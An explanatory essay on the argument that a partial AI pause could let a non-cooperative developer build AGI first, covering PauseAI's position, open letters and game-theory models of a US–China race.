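# The argument that the first AGI should not come from a non-cooperative developer

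## What pause advocates claim about a non-cooperative developer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do. Many AI companies are trying to build it, and some researchers, campaigners and politicians want them to stop, at least until somebody knows how to keep such a system under control. But if only some countries or companies stop, the others can continue, and one of them may build the first AGI.

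The PauseAI page *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* lists ways in which the activist group's own proposal, a halt to AI development, could fail. PauseAI warns that if one country pauses, the others will carry on, and the result could be that "the first AGI is developed by a non-cooperative actor", which the group expects would probably turn out badly. It also warns that the benefits of AI are so large that a rogue state or group might defy a ban and build it secretly, in which case "the first to achieve superintelligence would be a non-cooperative actor". Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

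A pause could fail because some countries never agree to it, or because someone cheats after every country has agreed. A worldwide treaty would solve the first problem, and PauseAI wants it to include monitoring and penalties to address the second.

In this debate, a pause means a halt to training AI systems above a set level of capability or computing power until stated conditions are met. People could usually keep using existing systems. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty that would stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. A system counts as more powerful if it has over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or is expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. All members of the United Nations would sign the treaty, and an agency similar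 to the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve new training runs and releases. Training above these limits could resume only where developers can guarantee safety, which PauseAI accepts may never happen.

### The argument in steps

PauseAI makes its case in a few sentences. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Some of those able to build AGI pause.
2. Others go on.
3. One of the others reaches AGI first.
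4. The AGI it builds is worse for the world than the alternative would have been.
5. So the pause must be global, and somebody must enforce it.

Opponents of a pause often accept premises 1 to 4 and draw the opposite conclusion, that nobody should pause. The blogger Scott Alexander satirised this position in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026. A supporter of a pause keeps proposing an agreement that would bind both the United States and China. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused, and would use its lead to destroy American freedoms. Alexander sides with the supporter and makes the opponent ridiculous, so the dialogue is poor evidence of how the average critic reasons. But the opponent's fear is recognisably one that PauseAI shares, that if one side stops and the other doesn't, the other will win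 and the result will be terrible.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* makes a more careful version of the opposing case. It grants that a pause could be seen as a moral obligation, but argues that the structure of the race makes pausing a "dominated strategy", meaning an option that leaves a player worse off than some other option whatever the rivals do. On this view, no rational actor bent on self-preservation can choose to pause, however dangerous superintelligence may be. The essay lists four conditions that a pause would need in order to work, and denies that any of them holds: the game continues indefinitely, the parties can verify each other's compliance, pausing is the rational choice, and uncertainty favours caution.

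PauseAI describes the situation in nearly the same terms, calling it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would do better if neither did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also applied the term to companies, reporting that AI developers thought they might need to slow down but that no lab could risk doing so alone.

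Pause advocates and those who want to keep building can accept the same premises and reach opposite conclusions, because premises 1 to 4 establish only that a partial pause could end badly. The case for a global pause also depends on believing that continuing at full speed is too dangerous and that governments could enforce a worldwide halt. Much of the disagreement is about these two further claims. Someone who thinks the halt is unenforceable, or the danger tolerable, will take the same four premises as a reason to keep building.

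It still matters whether the premise both sides share is true. If rivals would also stop, fail to catch up, or catch up but build something no worse, critics would lose their main objection to a pause by one country, and advocates would have one less reason to hold out for a treaty.

### What "non-cooperative" can mean

PauseAI never defines "non-cooperative". Elsewhere on the same page it refers to "potentially worse actors" getting to AGI first, to a "rogue (state) actor", and, in a passage about companies, to developers who are less safety-minded. The term could therefore describe at least three kinds of developer. One stays outside an agreement or breaks it, another is less careful than its rivals, and a third is hostile, meaning it would use AGI to dominate or harm others.

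These traits don't have to go together. A government might refuse to sign a treaty because it distrusts foreign inspectors, yet test its models more thoroughly than the signatories do. A company might keep every rule it has agreed to but be careless about everything the rules leave out. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The United States thus came close to being non-cooperative, at least in the sense of standing outside an agreement, though most Americans who worry about a non-cooperative developer presumably have someone else in mind.

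The distinction matters because the argument's later premises depend on different properties of the developer. A developer only has to be outside the agreement, or willing to break it, to continue while others pause. It needs chips, money and skilled staff to build AGI first, and it doesn't gain these by refusing to sign a treaty. Being less careful might help, since a developer that skips safety work has less to do before its next training run.

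A non-cooperative developer's AGI would be worse only if the developer had some dangerous trait besides staying outside an agreement, and which trait matters depends on the feared harm. If the harm is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own ends and humans cannot stop or correct it, the developer has to be less careful than the one it beat. If the harm is conquest or oppression, the developer has to be hostile and also careful enough that its AGI obeys it. These are nearly opposite reasons to fear a developer, so evidence that a country is reckless is not evidence that it is a competent tyrant, or the reverse.

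The demand for enforcement indirectly reintroduces the concern about hostility. If a country stays out because it fears that others will cheat, negotiators might win it over by offering good inspections. PauseAI falls back on punishment for a government set on using AGI against its neighbours.

Premise 4 also depends on what alternative one assumes. Protesters in San Francisco in November 2026 carried placards with the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Taken literally, the title implies that one developer's AGI could hardly be worse than another's. People who hold this view can still want a global pause, but their reason is that AGI would kill everyone no matter who built it, so a single holdout is enough to undo everyone else's restraint.

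### The public calls of 2023, 2025 and 2026

Campaigners have handled the problem of rivals differently over the years. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that has gathered 31,810 signatures. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

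A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) gave two replies to the objection that other countries would catch up during a pause. The first was that nobody "wins" by developing AI that is powerful, unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable, and the second was that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. The second reply may well have been right for a six-month pause, but PauseAI cannot use it, because its proposed pause has no end date and it explicitly says it is not asking for a six-month one. A longer pause gives a follower more time to catch up, so premise 3 is a much bigger problem for PauseAI than it was for the institute in 2023.

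The next large call came in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatories. The statement does not mention who would impose the prohibition or what should happen if a country ignored it. Supporters of a national ban and supporters of a treaty could therefore both sign it, which makes signatures easier to collect but leaves the question of non-cooperation largely unanswered.

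In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies issued an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun human understanding and control. They described the prisoner's dilemma again, with every company and every country under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own, and said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

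Pacing means running frontier AI research below full speed without stopping it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the employees as wanting the ability to brake if needed; they did not ask for pacing to begin. The signers disagreed about how useful that ability would be. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought survival required a coordinated slowdown because nobody was willing to stop alone.

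The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz passes on a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares, whose institute favours a far more drastic halt, thought the wording much too soft. He objected in particular that security measures and oversight, two of the things the employees wanted time for, would do little against machines that improve themselves.

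### Who wants one country to pause alone

Critics most often attack the idea of a unilateral pause, in which one country or company stops while others go on. Whether anybody wants this is disputed, and PauseAI's own documents support both answers. In its PauseAI proposal, the group wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", and it singled out the United States, or even California by itself. A few lines later, the group admitted that nobody can expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage through a long pause if others do not join.

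These two statements are just about compatible, since one is about what a country ought to do and the other is about what it is likely to do. The proposal is harder to reconcile with the page on how a pause might fail, where PauseAI gives a national pause that lets worse developers reach AGI first as an example of a compromise that might be worse than no pause at all. The best way to reconcile them is probably PauseAI's reason for singling out the United States, which is that virtually all the leading AI companies are there. If the leaders are all in one country, that country can stop and use the time to negotiate without being overtaken, but only for as long as their lead lasts.

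Alexander thinks it is a misreading to say that pause advocates want a unilateral pause. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" his supporter says, citing the people one would expect to want it. PauseAI says it is primarily asking for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the aim is for enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, who gave the keynote at a round of pause protests, describes company leaders committing to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then everyone else. Alexander adds that anyone who believes somebody is demanding a unilateral pause should name the person.

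Much of the street campaign fits his description. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reports that the French group Pause IA announced a march in Paris for 14 November 2026, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty. About 150 people with a similar demand gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco that month, shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. One of them, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, reasoned that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does, according to *Stop The AI Race* (enikos.gr). Some demands at a London march were looser. *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* (Yeni Şafak) quotes one protester calling for an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems and another calling for international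 regulation.

Since Alexander wrote, however, an example has appeared. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development in the United States. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the pause would last until a new federal regulator is operating and has set rules for safe development. Congress could meet that condition whatever China did. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, although the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

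MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. But the American restrictions would come first, and one of them, the ban on superintelligence, is permanent. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which covers much of what other people call AGI. A US law cannot shut down a laboratory in Shenzhen, so if the diplomacy and export controls failed, American developers would remain under the ban while foreign ones carried on, which is the situation PauseAI warns about.

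## Why one country's pause may not be matched by its rivals

PauseAI thinks that if Congress stopped American developers, foreign ones would have little reason to stop too, because a country gains a great deal from developing AI while the risks fall on the whole world. An older version of PauseAI's page called this a "classic tragedy of the commons".

Economists call the overuse of a shared resource a "tragedy of the commons". A herder who puts another cow on a common pasture keeps all of its milk but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so every herder keeps adding cows until there is no grass left. For AI, suppose that each of five countries can gain 10 by building advanced systems, and that each country's programme creates a risk with an expected harm of 4 to every one of the five. A country that stops gives up 10 and spares itself only 4, so it carries on. If all five reason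 this way, each ends up with 10 − 20 = −10, whereas each would have had 0 if they had all stopped.

The private gains to the United States are already very large. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on AI. A government that ordered a halt would immediately put much of that value at risk for a safety benefit it would share with everyone else.

The analogy is imperfect, though. One herder's restraint still does some good, and in the example a country that stops spares each of the other four a loss of 4. But AGI developers are also competing to be first, so a country that holds back makes its rival more likely to win and may not make the world any safer. PauseAI now describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which fits better. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised that game in 1950. In the usual version, two suspects are questioned separately and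 each gains by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Flood and Dresher worked at RAND, an American research organisation, and 75 years later three of its researchers applied their game to AGI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful approach and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The payoffs are as follows:

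- The country that builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B, which is what it gains from using AGI that somebody else built.
- If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country is first with probability x, which is less than a half.
- If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

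If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3 (illustrative numbers, not RAND's), each country can expect 60 when both are careful. A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Its expected value rises by 0.2 × 80 = 16, minus c, so it gains if c is less than 16. In general, a country gains by accelerating against a careful rival when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

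The table gives both countries' expected payoffs for a cost below that threshold and a cost above it, with Country 1's payoff first.

| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Careful | Accelerated | 34, 66 | 14, 46 |
| Accelerated | Careful | 66, 34 | 46, 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

When c is 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Country 1 does better by accelerating, whether its rival is careful (66 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 34). The same is true for Country 2, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 if both had been careful.

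When c is 30, a country whose rival is careful would lose by accelerating (46 against 60), so neither has any reason to abandon an agreement that the other is keeping. But if its rival accelerates, it still does better to accelerate too (30 against 14). It is therefore stable for both countries to be careful, and also for both to race. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both countries would prefer to be careful, but each has to believe that the other will be careful too.

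With these numbers, a country should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful too is greater than 16/c. That threshold is about 53% when c is 30, and only 16% when c is 100. So in a coordination game, greater danger makes cooperation easier, because each country needs less confidence that the other will be careful. When c is 10, the threshold is 160%, so even certainty that the rival will be careful is not enough.

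*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* claims that pausing is always a dominated strategy, which is false in the RAND model once c passes the threshold. The model does support the weaker claim that a country never benefits from being careful alone. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 loses 16 by being careful, even if c is 10,000. The dialogue on Astral Codex Ten fits the table quite well, since the supporter keeps proposing the top row and the opponent keeps replying with the payoffs of the second row.

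The weaker claim, however, comes from Abraham and colleagues' assumption that both countries lose c whenever either of them accelerates, even if the careful country wins. A careful country therefore can't reduce the danger by winning. This assumption might be reasonable if the danger is that the race itself leads to war, but it's much less reasonable if the danger is loss of control over the first AGI, since it should then matter who built that AGI and how.

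If the countries instead incurred c only when an accelerated programme won, a careful country facing an accelerating rival would incur it only 70% of the time. With the same numbers, that country would do better to be careful alone once c exceeded about 53. Whether a unilateral slowdown can ever be rational in this model therefore depends on how the model assigns c, a choice the RAND researchers made for simplicity.

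There is also a gap between the model and the policy that PauseAI wants. The careful countries in the RAND model are still building AGI, and one of them will certainly succeed. That is closer to pacing than to a pause. A country that stopped altogether would have almost no chance of being first while its rival went on, and as x approaches zero the threshold in the example rises from 16 to 40. A danger of 30 would be enough to sustain mutual caution but not enough to stop a country from cheating on a rival that had shut its laboratories. (This is only suggestive, because if both countries stopped, neither would get A or B.)

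### Repeated choices

Countries can revise their policies every few months, so a country that sees its rival accelerating can respond. Such repetition often makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player that cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. But cooperation fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither can be punished for cheating in that round, so both will cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

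AGI would end the game, but nobody knows when it would arrive, so Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with a fixed probability that AGI arrives in each. Until it does, both countries earn smaller returns from the AI they have so far. In the simplest version, each country picks a policy and sticks to it, and mutual caution is easier to sustain if careful development earns more in the meantime than accelerating. It may not, because the developer that releases stronger models sooner usually gets the customers. If accelerating earns more in the short run, the interim returns make cooperation harder.

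Retaliation is more promising. Under what game theorists call a grim trigger, both countries are careful until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. In the prisoner's dilemma from the table, with c at 10 and interim returns ignored, cooperating is worth 60. A country that cheats gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it doesn't, because its rival will then have joined the race. So cheating is the better choice only if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival reacts is above 62.5%.

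That is a high bar if inspectors can spot a large training run within months and AGI is years away. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a pause could work only if the game continued indefinitely, but in this example a pause can hold as long as the end date is uncertain and the rival reacts fast enough. The objection still has some force late in the race. Abraham and colleagues assume the chance of AGI is the same in every round, but acknowledge that in practice it may change as technology advances. If it rises, a pact that both countries would keep in the early years could become worth breaking just before the end, when breaking it would do the most harm.

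### The argument that the race is a coordination game

Some writers go further and deny that the AGI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to Katzke and Futerman and to Young, who describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game above.

A world in which nobody builds superintelligence serves as the baseline, with a value of zero. A country that builds it alone gets a prize if it keeps control of its system, and a disaster if it doesn't. It should prefer not to build if the expected disaster outweighs the expected prize. If disaster would be exactly as bad as winning would be good, the chance of disaster has to be above 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if disaster would be nine times as bad, and to 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. Most people would presumably say that human extinction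 is many times worse than winning is good, so even a fairly small risk ought to make a mutual pause stable.

I think the calculation is right as far as it goes, but it makes the problem look easier than it is.

A mutual pause can be stable and still never begin, because each country has to be confident that the other will join. The more a country fears losing the race, the more confident it has to be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and that this would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause too. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold rises to 71%. So the critics who warn about China are wrong if they mean that a country would always gain by cheating, but they have reason to demand much better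 evidence that China has stopped.

Rulers may also weigh the benefits of superintelligence differently from the people they govern. An ageing leader who expects it to extend his life might accept a risk that most citizens would refuse.

### When the leader pauses and the follower races

In Roussel and colleagues' model, unlike in the two previous arguments, it can be sensible for one country to pause while the other carries on. They released the model in May 2026 as a preprint, without peer review, and two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. But readers can check the formulas, which appear in full in an appendix.

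Roussel and colleagues' model differs from RAND's in two ways: one country can be ahead of the other, and the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the winner raced or paused. A country that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while one that pauses and wins never does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier modelled teams that skimp on safety to win, but the newer model allows catastrophe to be any amount worse than losing.

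A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. If the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0. C = 2 then means that the drop from losing to catastrophe is twice as large as the drop from winning to losing. Depending on C, the size of the lead, the winner's advantage and how uncertain the technology is, the countries find themselves in one of four "worlds":

- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears its rival's victory more than it fears catastrophe.
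- **Trust:** both would keep to a mutual pause, but both would also race if they expected the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.

Of these, subversion is the most relevant to a unilateral pause. Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), the leader's capability advantage is 0.2, and the uncertainty parameter σ is 0.1. The following numbers come from putting these values into the paper's formulas; this example is not in the paper.

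If both countries race, the leader wins about 88% of the time. Pausing costs the leader 0.15 of its 0.2 advantage, which cuts its chance of winning to 62% and raises the follower's from about 12% to 38%. But only the follower's AGI is now dangerous, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to 38% of 15%, or about 5.7%. With C = 2, the payoffs are:

| Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
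|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 0.45 | −0.20 | 15% |
| Pauses | Races | 0.51 | 0.21 | 5.7% |
| Races | Pauses | 0.53 | −0.26 | 14.6% |
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0% |

The leader does better to pause than to race (0.51 against 0.45), even though it knows that the follower will race. The follower has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause, so it does better to race while the leader pauses (0.21 against 0.12). This outcome, in which only the leader pauses, holds for any C between about 1.35 and 3.56. Below that range both countries race, and above it the only stable outcome is that both pause.

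In this case, the rival refuses to match the pause and triples its chance of building the first AGI, but the world is still safer than if nobody had paused. PauseAI's warning about national pauses is therefore not always right, at least if the concern is catastrophe. However, pausing makes the leader much more likely to lose the race.

How far this result applies to the real world depends on its assumptions, some of which make the leader's pause look better. One is that the follower's AGI is no more dangerous than the leader's would have been if it had raced. If the follower were more reckless and the chances of winning stayed the same, its AGI would need about a 51% chance of causing catastrophe for the leader's pause to make catastrophe more likely overall. That is well above the risk assumed here, but someone who expects a rival to build AGI with no safety work at all might find it plausible.

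The more serious problem is that "pausing" lowers a developer's capability by a fixed 0.15, however long the pause lasts. A leader that pauses in this model still wins more often than not, and somebody builds superintelligence even if both pause. PauseAI, by contrast, proposes an open-ended halt. If the leader stopped for long enough that the follower was sure to win, the chance of catastrophe would return to 15%, and the leader would have given up its lead without reducing the risk. So the result is better evidence for giving up part of a lead to improve safety than for pausing indefinitely.

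The size of the lead also matters. If the two countries are evenly matched, the same formulas give a race when C is below about 1.59, a Trust world up to about 8.86, and Safe Harmony beyond that. Evenly matched rivals may need only to reassure each other, but a country that is behind has less to lose by gambling, and reassurance from the leader won't remove that temptation. More uncertainty about the technology makes restraint more attractive to both. With σ at 0.2 instead of 0.1, Subversion covers only the range from about 0.70 to 1.57, and a mutual pause becomes stable at a much lower level of fear.

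### Pausing from behind

The country that is behind could also pause first. If the leader can see that it has stopped, the leader no longer needs to rush and can use its lead to make its system safer. A follower that is almost certain to lose the race anyway gives up little by stopping, and its people are less likely to die.

Roussel and colleagues have the countries choose simultaneously, so this possibility doesn't come up in their paper, but their formulas support it. In the same example with C = 1, both countries would normally race, and the follower's payoff would be −0.05. If the follower commits to a pause first, the leader does best to pause as well, and the follower's payoff rises to 0.12.

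The strategy depends mainly on the follower's commitment, though. Once the leader has paused, the follower could raise its payoff to 0.26 by resuming, and the leader knows this. The follower would have to make its pause hard to reverse, perhaps by letting the leader monitor its data centres or by giving up some of its chips. The strategy also requires that the follower prefer the leader's victory to an AI takeover, and that there be little value in building a second AGI after the leader has built the first. A government that expected the leader to treat it brutally would have no reason to lose on purpose. A follower that is close behind also has too good a chance of winning to give it up.

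In Subversion, where C is higher, the leader is frightened enough to pause whatever the follower does, so the follower no longer has to pause to get the leader to pause.

### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents a much bleaker model, in which the race is already under way and each of two countries can deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost I and, if the system is safe, takes most or all of its value V. If the system is unsafe, both countries suffer a ruinous loss D.

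Each country compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first. Both suffer D if things go wrong, no matter who deployed, so D cancels out and the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision. If the winner takes everything, a country will deploy as soon as V exceeds I/π, where π is the chance that the system is safe. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", in which countries deploy although they expect to lose by it.

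Suppose, for example, that an AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, requires an investment of 10, and would cost 500 if it caused a disaster. Countries would deploy it if it were worth more than 12.5, although it would need to be worth 137.5 to justify the risk. Doubling the cost of disaster raises the second threshold to 262.5 but leaves the first unchanged, so a bigger disaster enlarges the suicide region without deterring any country from deploying.

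This contradicts the RAND model less than it seems to. In the RAND table, too, the shared cost makes no difference to a country whose rival is accelerating. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate, whereas Abraham and colleagues also consider a careful rival, and in that case the cost does deter a country from accelerating. The bleak conclusion therefore applies to a country that is sure its rival will deploy regardless. If the rival would deploy only out of fear of being beaten, both countries could instead hold off, a third option that Tan's comparison leaves out.

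The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys and whenever they deploy. In Tan's formula for safety, π rises with the time spent on research, so if a country held back and its rival then took another year to deploy, the world would be safer. The comparison between leading and following leaves this out because both are evaluated at the same moment.

Tan considers what happens if each country believes that its own safety work is better than its rival's. The cost of disaster then returns to the calculation, but as a reason to deploy first. In the example above, a country that thinks its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70% safe gains an extra 50 from deploying first, just by preventing the rival's attempt. Since the investment costs only 10, it would deploy even an AGI with no economic value. Greater worry about catastrophe gives it a stronger reason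 to hurry. If both countries think this way, at least one of them is mistaken, and both hurry. The same formula implies that a country would have a reason to wait if it thought its rival was more careful, though few governments seem likely to admit that a rival is more careful than they are.

Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements would help, because they don't change the payoffs. He considers a deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying an uncertified AGI. The deposit would have to equal twice the cost of global ruin to remove the suicide region completely. He concedes that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. His other remedy is for the winner to share AGI's value with the loser. In the example, the loser would have to be guaranteed about 48% of that value for the winner to have no reason to rush.

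Sharing also helps in the RAND model, and less of it is needed. If the winner in the earlier example had to give 20 of its 100 to the loser, the temptation to accelerate would fall from 16 to 8. With a cost of 10, the countries would then be in a coordination game instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

### How afraid the rival has to be

In the RAND model and in Roussel and colleagues' model, a rival is more likely to match a pause if it fears catastrophe more. In Tan's model, greater fear makes no difference, or makes the rival speed up if it trusts its own safety work more than the other country's. The relevant estimate of the danger is the rival's own, which may be quite different from the pausing country's. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way, and acknowledge that real governments may not. Suppose that in the RAND example the United States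 puts the harm from acceleration at 30 and China puts it at 10. China will accelerate whatever the United States does. Knowing this, the United States will accelerate too, even if it is right about the danger.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of AI is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. From this they conclude that a moratorium may be closer to being in countries' self-interest than people commonly assume.

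The evidence for that conclusion is rather thin. Most of it concerns American opinion or the actions of friendly governments, and none of it measures how the Chinese leadership weighs loss of control against losing the race. Signing a declaration or founding a testing institute is also a far smaller sacrifice than stopping. President Trump's rejection of international AI regulation in September 2026 suggests that public concern in the United States had not yet changed what its government was willing to sign. PauseAI disputes the common belief that China would refuse to pause, but the models can't settle that, because they only show how frightened and how trusting a government would have to be to pause.

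Governments also have rivals at home, and Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president, with an election to win every four years, may sensibly choose a policy that is bad for the country in the long run. They also expect a mutual pause to be harder to sustain with more than two competitors. An agreement between the United States and China would have to hold despite the ambitions of companies in both countries, and of any third country that acquired enough chips to compete.

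## Whether a rival would overtake a country that slows down

A rival that carries on after another country slows down still has to catch up. People who worry about this usually have the United States and China in mind. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, considers only these two countries, because they build the best models and have most of the computing power. Europe has the money and talent to compete but hasn't shown much interest. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

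### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Release dates probably make the lead look shorter than it is, since a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, whereas Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the lead, which would make it about nine months. The two months are one writer's estimate, which nobody outside the labs can easily check.

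Some measurements give a smaller gap. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found China's best open-weight models (which anyone can download) four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But the average difference in score was eight points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year by which Epoch AI estimates the frontier rises. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps, so a model may match a four-month-old competitor and still be much further behind the newest one. For a country thinking of slowing down, the distance to the newest model matters more, because a rival country would have to cover that distance to catch up.

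The smallest gap comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the two countries' best models. *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) attributes this number to Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers, and notes that the gap there was 17% in 2023. There is no obvious way to convert a gap in votes into months, and people may stop noticing improvements in a chatbot's answers well before models stop getting better at research.

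More recent scores favour the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months. However, an earlier model in the same family, Kimi K3, had topped Arena's coding leaderboard months earlier, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. Seven months is a reasonable central estimate of the gap, but a single strong release or a change of test can move it by several months.

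### Turning chips into months

Much of the American lead comes from having more computing power for building and running AI. The top US labs have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects this advantage to put the US labs about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past.

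Such a large advantage produces a fairly modest lead because each step up in capability requires a multiple of the compute that the previous step required. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount, each adds about three and a quarter months. (This is a simplification of IFP's result, but it's useful for rough calculations.)

The measured gap is only about half of 13 months, so something must be helping the Chinese labs. IFP's main candidate is distillation, which Toner (2026) defines in US Senate testimony as prompting one model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for another. For example, a Chinese lab might send an American model a million programming problems and train its own model on the solutions.

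Training a model on a stronger model's answers takes much less computing power than having it discover the solutions itself. American labs rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that succeed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that such techniques now take up more than half of American firms' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In an experiment by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after the lab trained it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model.

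IFP used evidence of this kind to estimate that distillation makes up about 6.5 of the 13 months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, reached a similar conclusion, saying in the same publication that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

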